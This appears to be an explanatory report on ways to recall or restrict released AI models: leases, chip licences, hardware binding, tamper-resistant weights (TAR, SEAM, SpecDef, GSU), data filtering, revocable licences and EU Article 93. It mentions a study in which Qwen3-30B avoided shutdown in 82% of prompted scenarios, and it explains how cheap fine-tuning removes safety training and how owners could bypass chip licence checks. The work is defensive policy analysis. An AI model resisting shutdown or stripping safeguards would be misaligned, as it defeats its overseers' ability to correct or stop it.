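A short lease lets the developer stop a dangerous model quickly, but it leaves honest users without a model sooner if the renewal server breaks down. The illustrative figures below assume that equal numbers of leases run out each day and that each machine renews only when its lease runs out.

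With 7-day leases, a copy can run for up to seven days after the developer revokes the model, and on average it runs for half the lease, or 3.5 days. If the server fails for two days when nothing has been revoked, two-sevenths of the leases run out, so 29% of honest users lose the model until the server comes back. With 30-day leases, copies take 15 days to stop on average, but the same failure affects only two-thirtieths of users, or 7%.

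Under these assumptions, a shorter lease speeds up recall but cuts off more honest users when renewal fails. For a lease of *L* days and a renewal failure of *D* days, with *D* shorter than *L*, a recall takes effect after *L*/2 days on average, and the failure cuts off a share *D*/*L* of honest users. The product of the two is *D*/2 for any lease length, so halving the delay doubles the share of honest users who lose the model.

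Machines could avoid most of this by renewing early. A machine that renews a 3-day lease every day has between two and three days left. A 2-day server failure then stops no machines, provided that they try again as soon as the server returns. Revoked copies stop after 2.5 days on average.

| Lease | When machines renew | Average time to stop after revocation | Longest time to stop | Honest users a 2-day failure stops |
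|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | When the lease runs out | 3.5 days | 7 days | 29% |
| 30 days | When the lease runs out | 15 days | 30 days | 7% |
| 7 days | Every day | 6.5 days | 7 days | None |
| 3 days | Every day | 2.5 days | 3 days | None |

The longest time matters most against a determined attacker, who will renew at the last opportunity and then disconnect the machine. The 3-day lease is the best of the four on that measure, but it requires a connection every day or so, which rules out using it on a ship at sea or in a laboratory that keeps its computers off the internet.

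Gomes has two suggestions for places like these. The hardware can check a signed licence without a connection, and somebody can bring in each new licence by hand. A missed renewal can also slow the machine down or restrict what it can do instead of stopping it. The second option is better for a hospital, but it weakens the recall, because a model that helps with weapons is still dangerous when it answers slowly. A developer could give long leases to vetted customers and short ones to everybody else, and accept that a recall would reach the vetted customers last.

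### Licensing the chip

A permission can also apply to the processor, whatever model it runs. In offline licensing, an AI chip stops working unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version that manufacturers might add to existing chips by updating the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. Petrie's main aims are to enforce export rules and prevent unregulated training of dangerous models.

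Each licence is a file containing one chip's identity, a licence number and an amount of use, with the regulator's digital signature. When the chip starts up, it checks for a licence that matches its identity, has a valid signature and has a higher number than any it has used. If it finds one, it records the number, adds the permitted use to a meter and runs normally. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and checks for another licence, and it can't calculate anything without one.

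Petrie measures use in clock cycles, the basic ticks of a processor. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second. The regulator revokes permission by not issuing the next licence.

The design requires three security features, because an owner could otherwise get round it very cheaply:

- **Firmware verification** makes the chip refuse firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed. Without it, the owner could install a version with the licence check removed.
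- **Rollback protection** stops the owner from reinstalling an older version, which the manufacturer did sign but which has no licence check. The chip stores the lowest version number it will accept, and that number can only go up.
- **Secure non-volatile memory** keeps its contents when the power is off and is hard for the owner to rewrite. The chip uses it to remember which licences it has used. If the owner could erase the record, one licence would last forever.

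Petrie infers from NVIDIA's published description that the H100 has all three, though it is unclear how much secure memory is free for recording licences. A chip without secure memory could instead generate a new request containing a random number each time it starts, and wait for the regulator to sign it.

Licences that count use, unlike leases that run to a date, can be saved for later, because a chip uses up no cycles while it is switched off. Six unused licences of the example size would keep a chip running for more than six weeks after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that the regulator issue more only after receiving an attestation report showing that the chip has used its old ones.

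Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, are a more ambitious proposal. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe an AI chip sealed in a tamper-proof box with a second, smaller processor. The second processor monitors every instruction and data transfer, and can block work that breaks a rule. One possible rule is a licence check, and others might limit how much computing goes into training a model. The rules could change after the chip was sold, and Gomes notes that either the chip's owner or a group of states acting jointly could control those changes.

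*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares FlexHEG with another of Petrie's designs, which scatters thousands of small licence-checking blocks across the chip. An attacker would have to disable many blocks, but they are all physically exposed. FlexHEG's single processor is easier to enclose, but an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole system. Ansari thinks on-chip metering of this kind still needs research, and cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Petrie thinks firmware licensing, by contrast, is possible within a year.

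### Licensing a model

A model lease allows a more targeted recall than a chip licence. Suppose a hospital runs three models on the same chips, and the developer of one finds that it recommends dangerous drug doses. If that model is on a lease, its developer can stop it and leave the other two running. With Petrie's licences, the regulator can only stop the chips, which shuts down all three. So a regulator would probably use chip licences against an owner it distrusted, and hardly ever to correct a faulty model.

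Chip licences also don't cover every machine that can run a model. Gomes notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed versions of open models on consumer hardware. A regulator that licensed only data-centre chips could not stop those copies. A model lease covers every copy of the encrypted file on any machine, but it excludes honest users whose computers have no trusted hardware.

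Chip licences have one advantage over leases in that they can affect weights the developer has already published without protection. Holders of those weights don't need a key, so a lease can't restrict them. A chip that needed a licence could refuse to run anything, including an old open-weight model. To refuse only that model, it would need something like the FlexHEG processor and a reliable way of recognising the model. Recognising an exact copy would be easy, but recognising a derivative runs into the tracing problem that Casper and colleagues describe.

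Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a stricter form of model licensing, called model locking. The chips that train a model encrypt its weights whenever they leave the chips, so nobody can deploy the model elsewhere without a key from an oversight body. The developer can train and test the model on those chips, but can't publish usable weights without the body's approval. The weights would be protected before anybody could leak or steal an unencrypted copy. As described, the body approves a model once, so it would need to issue keys that expire to be able to recall the model later. They acknowledge that locking wouldn't stop the developer from misusing the model itself.

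### Models tied to one device

Some proposals tie a model to particular hardware without requiring renewed permission. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) distinguishes soft locks, which make a model run slowly on unauthorised hardware, from hard locks, which bind the model cryptographically to a fingerprint of the hardware. Tessera is a hard binding, since only one chip can open the key. The company Taalas goes furthest, making chips with a single model built permanently into the silicon. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* puts their speed at about 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second for each user, roughly ten times that of a GPU.

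Binding restricts which devices a model can run on, but without a lease to limit how long it runs, the model keeps working on those devices after the developer withdraws it. Binding still removes one of the main obstacles to recall, because a developer that has locked a key to each device has a list of the devices. It knows how many copies can run and, if it kept sales records, whom to contact.

A Taalas chip has a model's weights built in, so recalling the model would mean recalling the chip. The maker could count the chips it had sold and ask for them back, but it couldn't correct the weights remotely, and owners could refuse to return their chips. To stop a chip remotely, the maker would have to build in a licence check before selling it.

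## The case for safeguards built into the released weights

Leases work only on machines with trusted hardware. For other machines, some researchers propose changing the weights before release so that the model stays safe whoever holds it. The developer would then need to recall models less often. The ten would-be weapon makers from the earlier example could keep their copies, because the copies would be of little use for making weapons.

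Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that developers have a legal reason to build safeguards into the weights they release. Tort law requires developers to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, so a developer may be liable if anyone can easily use its model to cause serious harm. Honest users would benefit too. Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts, for example, may end up with one that refuses fewer harmful requests.

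### Why ordinary safeguards come off

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model still has the knowledge needed to answer them, and a little fine-tuning brings it out. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, costing less than $0.20, broke the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Filters that check a model's answers don't help, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without them.

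Fine-tuning changes a model's weights in small steps. At each step, a program measures the model's error, called the loss, on some example answers. It then calculates the gradient *g*, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The weights *θ* become *θ* − *ηg*, where the learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. An attacker repeats this with harmful examples until the model gives harmful answers.

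A lasting safeguard has to make an attacker's fine-tuning fail, or force the attacker to teach the model a great deal. Researchers often test this with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge related to the dangerous material but leave out the dangerous material itself. A model that guesses at random scores about 25%. Researchers remove the knowledge from a model, fine-tune the model to try to restore it, and check whether the score recovers.

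### Training against simulated attacks

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method from Tamirisa and colleagues, starts from a model after a simpler procedure has already removed the dangerous knowledge by scrambling the model's internal response to text on the subject. That removal doesn't last on its own, so the developer then trains the model against simulated attacks. In each round, the attacker fine-tunes the model on dangerous text for 64 steps, and the developer adjusts the starting weights so that the same attack would have been less effective. The developer publishes the weights that result after 750 rounds.

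The defender is looking for weights *θ* that minimise

*a* · E[*R*(attack(*θ*))] + *b* · *K*(*θ*)

Here attack(*θ*) is the weights after an attack, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. *R* is low when the attacked model is still useless on the dangerous subject. *K* is low when the model handles ordinary text as well as before and its internal activity on that text has hardly changed. The constants *a* and *b* set how much ordinary ability the developer will give up for resistance.

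Tamirisa and colleagues found that rewarding the model for staying as uncertain as possible about the next word kept the attacker's loss high throughout the attack. This worked better than the obvious choice for *R*, which is to make the attacker's loss as large as possible. With that choice, the loss exploded in the attacker's first few steps, and the attacker then quickly recovered.

The tests of TAR used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, and up to 26 different attacks, most of which ran for 500 steps. The table gives percentages of correct answers. The general knowledge columns show scores on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and leave out the subjects related to the removed field.

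| Field removed | WMDP score, no safeguard | Best rival method, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, no safeguard | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

TAR kept the scores close to guessing, but it lowered general knowledge by an average of 10.6 points. A biologist would probably see a larger loss, because the general test for the biosecurity model leaves out related subjects. A developer can preserve more general knowledge by accepting less protection. With *a* set to 1 instead of 4, the biosecurity model scored 62.5% on general knowledge, and attackers brought its score on dangerous knowledge back up to 39.9%.

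TAR did less well at protecting refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Users can still adapt a TAR model to unrelated work. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biosecurity version on economics texts, its economics score rose by five points, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. They warn, though, that fine-tuning on data that includes text on the removed subject may make the model perform badly in general. A vaccine company would have trouble keeping such text out of its data.

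### Making harmful training ruin the model

With SEAM, the method in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, an attacker can still train the model, but the training wrecks it. The developer calculates two gradients, *g*ₐ on harmful examples and *g*ᵦ on useful ones, and then *S*, the cosine of the angle between them. *S* is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The developer trains the model to make *S* as low as possible, so that later training on harmful examples makes the model worse at useful tasks.

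A small step on harmful examples changes the loss on useful tasks by about −*η*‖*g*ₐ‖‖*g*ᵦ‖*S*, where the bars denote gradient length. When *S* is negative, the loss increases, so each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at useful tasks. The formula is symmetric, so a step on useful examples should also make the model slightly worse at harmful ones.

The full objective is *U* + *αP* + *βS*. *U* pushes the model away from harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model in the process. *P* trains the model to refuse. When the researchers removed *S*, attacks no longer reduced the model's general ability, which supports their explanation of why the method works.

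Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on five models with 3 to 8 billion weights, mainly Llama-2-7B. Before any attack, SEAM lowered that model's average score on four general tests only from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model could still learn ordinary tasks about as well as before. The attacks trained it on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps, at learning rates that varied up to tenfold. The strongest attack lowered the average on the general tests to below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of them.

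The SEAM paper defines a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its average score for general ability stays above 30%, and it reports that no attack in its main set achieved this. In another test, however, the defence was trained on seven categories of harm and attacked with the other seven. At the lowest learning rate, the model scored 11.7% for harmfulness and 49.7% for general ability, which meets the paper's definition of compromised. SEAM still reduced the harm, since an unprotected model scored 27.1% for harmfulness in the same test.

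An attacker who ruins a copy still has the original file or can download it again, so they lose only the work put into one attempt and can try a gentler method next. Wang and colleagues tested some attacks designed with the defence in mind, but left for future work those that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving the model's general ability. They also lacked the resources to test very large models.

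### Making all further training slow

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents SpecDef, a method that makes a model very hard to train while leaving its answers almost unchanged. It works because different weights can produce the same output.

Suppose a tiny model has a single weight of 2, which it multiplies by the input. For an input of 1 it answers 2, and a trainer wants 3. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01, one step moves the weight to 2.01. Suppose the weight is then replaced with two weights, 2,000 and 0.001, which the model applies one after the other. The answer is still 2, but the loss is far more sensitive to the small weight. A step at the same learning rate moves that weight from 0.001 to about 20, so the model answers roughly 40,000. To keep the error from growing, the trainer would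 need a learning rate below about 0.0000005. At that rate, the other weights in a real model would hardly move.

SpecDef is designed to slow the retraining of a language model by altering its large tables of weights. It factors a table into a set of directions, each with a strength called a singular value, then multiplies the largest singular values by a factor *α* and inserts an extra layer that divides them by *α* again. The two changes cancel out when the model runs, but the loss now curves much more sharply as the weights change. Under favourable conditions, the best training method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to finish in about √(2*LD*²/*ε*) steps, where *L* is the sharpest curvature, *D* is the distance the weights have to travel, and *ε* is the remaining error the trainer will accept. If *L* becomes 100 times larger, the guaranteed number of steps becomes ten times larger.

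Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to the 25 largest singular values in each of five layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Even multiplying these values by a billion changed no general benchmark score by more than about a point. They then tried to teach biosecurity knowledge back to a version of the model that had lost it, using several learning rates. Without SpecDef, the model answered more than 60% of the questions correctly within about 120 training steps at every rate. With *α* at 10,000, it broke down after about a dozen steps at every rate. They count this as a success because a broken model is useless to the attacker.

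They got similar results on GPT-OSS-20B, which has 20 billion weights, although an *α* of 1,000 was too small to stop training on that model. They also protected Stable Diffusion, an image generator, after removing its ability to produce nudity. Fine-tuning brought nudity back in about 119 of 205 images from the unprotected version and in none from the protected one.

SpecDef takes seconds to apply and has almost no effect on people who only want to run the model. It is a much bigger problem for people who want to adapt the model, because it blocks training on all data, including a hospital's or a law firm's. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions will block only certain kinds of training. They recommend the method mainly against accidental removal of safeguards, since they prove that a knowledgeable attacker can undo it by making the model larger.

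### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The most direct approach is to remove dangerous documents from the training data before pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Language models acquire most of their knowledge in this stage, from enormous amounts of text, so the model never learns what the removed documents contain. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, because there is no hidden knowledge to uncover with a few examples.

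The best-known demonstration is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and others. Casper and colleagues report that its multi-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The filter also removed many harmless documents. Casper and O'Brien co-wrote both papers, so this account is not independent.

Casper and colleagues find that filtering works better for some dangers than for others. Removing an entire scientific field, such as the biology relevant to weapons, seems to produce a lasting safeguard, but removing toxic language or a narrow scientific topic doesn't reliably do so. Another team found a version of filtering ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Filtering is also difficult for computer security, because the text that teaches people to defend a system also teaches them to attack it.

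A model may also infer dangerous information from harmless documents, and larger models may need stricter filtering because they learn more from each example. Developers may discover that a filter has failed only at the end of a long training run, and correcting it may mean retraining the model from the beginning.

Filtering also can't stop people from giving the model information when they use it. Someone with a dangerous paper can paste it into the prompt and ask for an explanation, even if the model's training data didn't cover the subject.

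### Keeping a model from learning something new

Ordinary unlearning changes a model's current outputs but does little to stop it from acquiring knowledge later. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who worries that users will teach a released model something it never knew, such as private facts about particular people. In one experiment, an unlearning method called RMU reduced a model's score for reproducing forbidden facts to 0.032, but fine-tuning on other facts about the same people raised it to 0.257.

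Gradient-Sealed Unlearning (GSU) has three stages. First, the developer trains a throwaway copy of the model on examples of the forbidden subject. Second, the developer compares this copy with the original to identify which internal gates open wider as the model learns the subject. Third, the developer trains the original so that those gates stay nearly shut on forbidden material.

A gate's response is almost flat when its input *u* is far below zero, so changing the weights behind it has almost no effect on the loss, and training gets little gradient for updating those weights. GSU therefore adds a penalty to the usual unlearning objective, equal to the average of max(0, *u* − *τ*)² over the chosen gates, where *τ* is a negative threshold. A gate whose input is already below *τ* adds nothing to the penalty.

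Li and colleagues tested GSU on Llama 3 and Qwen3.5 models with 1 to 9 billion weights, using facts about 20 authors the models had not studied. They adjusted each defence so that the model kept at least 95% of its ordinary ability. In the harder test, the developer and the attacker had different facts about those authors. On the smallest Llama model, the best score an attacker could reach while keeping 90% of the model's ordinary ability fell from 50.1% to 27.9%. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 53.7% to 86.2%, so the defended model was more vulnerable. On Qwen3.5-9B, the attacker's score halfway through training was 92.9% with GSU and 90.9% without it. The score with GSU fell to 45.1% only when the developer had exactly the facts the attacker would use, which a developer could rarely expect.

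GSU did better at preventing attackers from restoring removed knowledge. After attacks on Zephyr-7B, the biosecurity score was 34.1% with GSU and 65.4% with no defence, though an older method did nearly as well as GSU, at 34.8%. Three smaller models treated with GSU could still learn economics about as well as undefended ones.

GSU might help a developer that has already filtered its training data, since it is meant to keep a model from learning what it was never taught. The Qwen result suggests that it isn't ready for that use on larger models.

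### How a lasting safeguard differs from a recall

A safeguard in the weights can only protect against dangers the developer thought of before release, whereas a recall can deal with dangers discovered afterwards. Removing biosecurity knowledge from the weights, for example, would not have stopped the GPT-4o update from flattering users and encouraging self-harm. Built-in safeguards could make recalls rarer for weapons and other known dangers, but they do little about the unexpected problems that make developers want a recall.

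While developing TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues found an attack that broke an early version. Adding that attack to the training lowered the biosecurity score after such attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%. After publishing, they discovered that the ordinary data they had trained on contained a lot of the text they meant to remove, which left the models open to certain prompts. They cleaned the data and trained new models. Later users could download the repaired models, but the copies people already had kept the weakness.

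The developer can't relax a safeguard after release either. In a new epidemic, public health laboratories might need the knowledge of viruses that a developer had removed. A company that hosts its model could restore that knowledge for vetted laboratories the same day, but a company that had published a filtered model would have to train and release a new one. The work involved depends on the method. SpecDef takes seconds to apply to a new version, TAR needs another round of simulated attacks, and changing the filter may require repeating the pretraining.

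Lasting safeguards can also get in the way of people trying to improve a model. Suppose a hospital finds that its model recommends the wrong dose of a rare drug. With ordinary open weights, the hospital can fine-tune the model on correct examples, but if the developer has applied SpecDef, it can't and must wait for the developer to publish a new version. SEAM could cause trouble for a team that trains the model to recognise abuse, because its training data would contain the abuse. Only the developer can avoid these problems, by keeping an unprotected original and correcting that.

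*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) describes a conflict between safety and security. Safety requires that a model's builders can reliably change its behaviour, for example to make it stop, while security requires that attackers can't. With open weights, both groups have the same tools. Hoscilowicz tested Qwen3-30B Instruct in 76 scenarios that invite behaviour such as avoiding shutdown. Another AI model judged that Qwen showed such behaviour in 82% of valid answers when a short instruction encouraged it, and in 3% when an instruction forbade it. The test is small, but the gap suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on who writes the instruction.

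A safeguard that resisted every change would protect the model from attackers, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting the model's mistakes. To let well-meaning holders make corrections, a safeguard would have to distinguish their training from an attacker's by the data alone, since the weights contain no information about who is changing them. TAR, SEAM and GSU are all designed to do this by reacting only to certain kinds of text. This works when the legitimate training is on economics, but it becomes harder the closer a legitimate project comes to the forbidden subject.

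Tamirisa and colleagues recommend lasting safeguards only as a supplement to other measures, because attackers can eventually bypass them. These methods have performed worse in other researchers' tests than in their inventors' own. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set stricter limits for publishing weights than for hosting a model.

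## The case for licences that can be revoked

A developer that has published ordinary weights can still ask holders to delete them. A revocable licence would turn that request into a legal duty. It needs no special chip and no change to the weights, and the developer could revoke it over a fault that nobody foresaw before release.

Open-weight models normally come with a licence that sets out what other people may do with them. Many developers borrow theirs from open-source software, where permission, once given, is permanent. In *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*, Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024) want permissions for AI models to be revocable. Gagnon and Benjamin are partners at the law firm BCF, and one of their co-authors is general counsel of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

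### What the developer could demand

The proposal takes an existing open-source licence and adds a clause, marked by an "M" for "modifiable" in the name, as in M-Apache 2.0. Under the clause, the developer may require all users to do any of these things:

- move to a newer version of the model;
- accept new restrictions on what they use it for;
- stop using it.

To prevent abuse, Gagnon and colleagues attach conditions. The developer must act in good faith, and only to fix a demonstrable shortcoming, prevent harm to society or avoid legal liability. It must treat all users in the same situation alike, so it can't cut off a competitor or somebody who is suing it. It can't use the clause to start charging. A new restriction must be clear enough for users to know whether they are complying, which rules out a ban on "evil purposes". Users who have passed the model on must also pass on the notice.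 Users should get time to comply, depending on how serious the problem is and how hard it is to switch.

In the paper's main example, a developer publishes a model that analyses how people move, to help prevent accidents at work. The developer learns that somebody is using it for mass surveillance, by recognising people's gait, and bans that use for everyone. If the model also picked out workers who need a break, but did this badly for women, the developer could ban gait analysis and offer software that corrects the bias. If it found behaviour that someone had hidden in the model, it could revoke the licence altogether. In each case users would have 30 days.

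That is slower than the day or so Anthropic took to switch off Fable 5, but a hospital would need the time. The draft clauses that Gagnon and colleagues wrote for the Apache and MIT licences contain no grace period. A developer who copied them unchanged could demand that everyone stop using the model the same day.

### Why a developer might want this power

Some of the reasons for revocable licences, such as the limits of testing before release, are also reasons for hosting. Gagnon and colleagues add that views on which uses are acceptable change over time, and that there may be problems with how a model was made. A developer may find out after release that the model's training data included personal information, or that the older model it was built from was not properly licensed.

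The most distinctive argument for revocable licences is about liability. Open-source licences disclaim responsibility for whatever the software does, but courts don't always honour this. In Quebec, no waiver covers bodily harm, and in several US states a disclaimer doesn't protect against gross negligence. A disclaimer also applies only to people who accepted the licence, and a patient harmed by a hospital's model has probably never seen it. A developer that learns of a dangerous fault can publish a warning, but under a permanent licence it can't make anyone stop using the model, and its possible liability may keep growing.

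Gagnon and colleagues expect some users to avoid models under revocable licences, because they might have to replace them at short notice. They reply that companies increasingly build their products to work with several language models, which makes switching easier. But they later say that replacing a model takes substantial testing and fine-tuning, and that nobody should underestimate the effect of a revocation. The second description seems closer to the hospital's position. Gagnon and colleagues also argue that a revocation clause could lead to more releases, since some developers now withhold models for fear of a commitment they can't undo. They offer no evidence on which effect would be larger.

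Many open-source advocates would not call such a licence open source, and Gagnon and colleagues themselves describe it as a departure from tradition.

### Licences that restrict use

Some developers already publish models under Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, which forbid particular uses. For instance, the developer of a model that identifies bacterial diseases could forbid users to rely on it alone for a diagnosis. With a RAIL, the developer has to think of the forbidden uses before release. An M-licence has the same aim but lets the developer add a prohibition when a problem appears. Gagnon and colleagues say that drafters could amend RAILs to include the same mechanism.

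The RAIL-type licence terms printed in *Stronger Together* (2023) already go part of the way towards a revocable licence. They let the developer restrict use that breaks the licence, "remotely or otherwise", and update the model electronically. Users must make "reasonable efforts" to run the latest version. This is a mild power to force updates, and a hospital that had tested the old version on its own cases could probably argue that keeping it was reasonable.

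Developers have gone back and forth on use restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) reports that the image generator Stable Diffusion first came out under a licence with such restrictions, then moved to an open-source licence, and later went back. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released its successor, R1, under the MIT licence, which has no such restrictions. The paper attributes some of this hesitation to uncertainty about the clauses, which are not standardised and which no court has tested.

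### The licences now in force

Whether a developer can take a permission back depends on which of a few common texts it chose.

| Terms | Can the developer end the permission? | Grounds | People who got their copy from somebody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | No, apart from patent rights | The user brings a patent lawsuit over the material | They get the same lasting permission |
| Llama 4 licence | Yes, user by user | The user breaks a term, or sues claiming that Llama 4 infringes their rights | The terms apply to anyone who uses any part of the model |
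| Gemma terms, for models before Gemma 4 | Yes, user by user | The user breaks a term, including a use policy that Google can update | The terms apply whatever the source of the copy |
| M-Apache 2.0 (proposed) | Yes, for all users together | A fault, liability or harm to society, in good faith | The duty starts when the notice reaches them |

Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT let people use, change and share a model with few conditions, mainly that they keep the licence text and the credits. The MIT licence doesn't mention revocation. Apache 2.0 makes the copyright permission irrevocable, and a user who files a patent lawsuit over the model loses only the permission to use the patents. A developer can release its next version on stricter terms, but anyone with the old version may keep using it under the original terms.

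Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), a user accepts the terms by clicking a button or by using or distributing any part of the model. Anyone who passes the model on must include a copy of the agreement. Meta may terminate the agreement with a user who breaks any term, and that user must then delete the model and stop using it. Meta can't terminate because of a fault in the model itself, so if it discovered that Llama 4 gave wrong drug doses, it couldn't end the licence of a hospital that had followed the terms.

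Meta can also withhold permission from the start. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* denies people who live in the European Union, and companies based there, the rights to any Llama 4 model that handles more than one kind of data, such as images and text. They can still use products that other companies have built with the models.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* are broader. They apply to Gemma "regardless of the source" of the copy, and they cover derivatives, including other models trained on Gemma's output to behave like it. If Google terminates a user's agreement, the user must delete Gemma and all its derivatives. Google also reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms. It could ask a host to restrict a hosted copy, but it has no connection to a downloaded copy that would let it do the same.

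Google's terms for Gemma come closest to the proposal's power to add restrictions. They ban the uses listed in the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which Google reserves the right to update, so it could add a ban and then terminate the agreement with anybody who ignored it. Neither document contains the promises of good faith and equal treatment that Gagnon and colleagues ask for. A user who had accepted the earlier list might also persuade a court that the later one didn't apply to them.

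Both companies have since moved to permanent permissions for new open models. Google published Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in April 2026 (Google's *Gemma 4* (2026)). In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, under the same licence (Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026)). In his blog post *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) called the new licence a step up from "the janky Llama licenses of old". Older Gemma and Llama models stay under the older terms, but for the new models Google and Meta have given up even the narrow right to end the agreement of someone who misuses them. An M-licence would have to attract users who can now get models from Google and Meta without that restriction.

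### Whether copyright covers weights

A licence permits something that the law would otherwise forbid. For software, that law is mostly copyright. If copyright covers model weights, anyone who copies them without permission infringes the developer's rights, even if they got the file from a stranger and never saw a licence. A developer that revoked permission could then sue any holder it could find.

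It isn't clear that model weights qualify for copyright. Copyright in the United States protects what a human author has created. People choose the training data and design the training program, but the program sets the values of the weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) concludes that AI companies "may have no legal power" over what people do with released weights. PyTorch, a machine-learning software project, notes that copyright, database rights and trade secrets can all apply to models, and that the rules differ by country. Trade-secret law can hardly protect a file that its owner has posted for everyone to download.

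If copyright doesn't apply, the developer can still rely on contract, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose Ana downloads a model, accepts the terms and posts a copy without the terms, and Ben downloads that copy. Ana has broken her contract, but Ben never made one. *The Mirage* makes this argument about text written by a model, which other companies can collect and train on without agreeing to anything. For weights, Meta and Google try to bind people like Ben by treating use as acceptance. A court might accept that for a company that had plainly read the terms, and reject it for Ben.

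Legislators can also require licensees to stop using a model once their licence is revoked. *The Mirage* quotes a rule like this, apparently from California's AI Transparency Act, that applies to third-party licensees of generative AI systems. Such a rule would help a developer only if its licence allowed revocation, and the developer would still have to find the licensee.

Doubt about whether copyright covers model weights may matter less in practice than in theory. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), the law firm Cooley's advice to companies, treats the licence as the first legal question to settle before using an open-weight model. A company that takes such advice will usually delete a model rather than pay to find out whether copyright covers it.

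### The European Union's power to order a recall

A government can require a recall without relying on the licence. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict the supply of a general-purpose AI model, or to withdraw or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate" (the European Commission's *Article 93*). The Commission can also ask the provider to meet its ordinary duties under the Act, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious concerns about harm across the Union. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*.

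The Act allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures available. The Act uses the word "request" for these measures, but it also allows the Commission to fine a provider that doesn't comply.

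An order could work fully for a hosted model, since the provider would switch it off for European users, or for everybody if it couldn't identify them. With open weights, the provider could stop supplying the model. The Act defines "making available on the market" as supplying a model for distribution or use in the Union as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays (SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*). A free download from a company's page could therefore count, and the Commission could have the company take it down.

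Recalling copies that people already hold is harder, because Article 93 is addressed to providers and a hospital running a downloaded model is not usually one. The provider would have to get the hospital to stop. It could only ask under Apache 2.0, and under the Llama 4 licence it could insist only if the hospital had broken a term. An M-licence would give the provider a right to insist, so the licence and Article 93 would work better together than either does alone.

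If the Commission applied the Act's loose definition of recall to weights, a provider might satisfy it by writing to every known user and publishing a notice, even if most copies kept running.

### Models that developers have taken down

Microsoft's deletion of WizardLM 2 shows how little a developer can do without a right to revoke its licence. Microsoft had published the model under an Apache licence, which Gagnon and colleagues point out it can't retract. That licence allowed other people to upload the model again after Microsoft deleted it.

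Some of those who kept WizardLM 2 available were ordinary businesses. OctoAI, which ran open models for paying customers, had put it online almost as soon as it appeared. After Microsoft withdrew the model, OctoAI ran its own toxicity tests and posted the results with an invitation to try it (OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*). OctoAI planned to keep swapping in the best version, so it listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the Mistral model Microsoft had built it on. Someone searching for WizardLM by name could have missed it.

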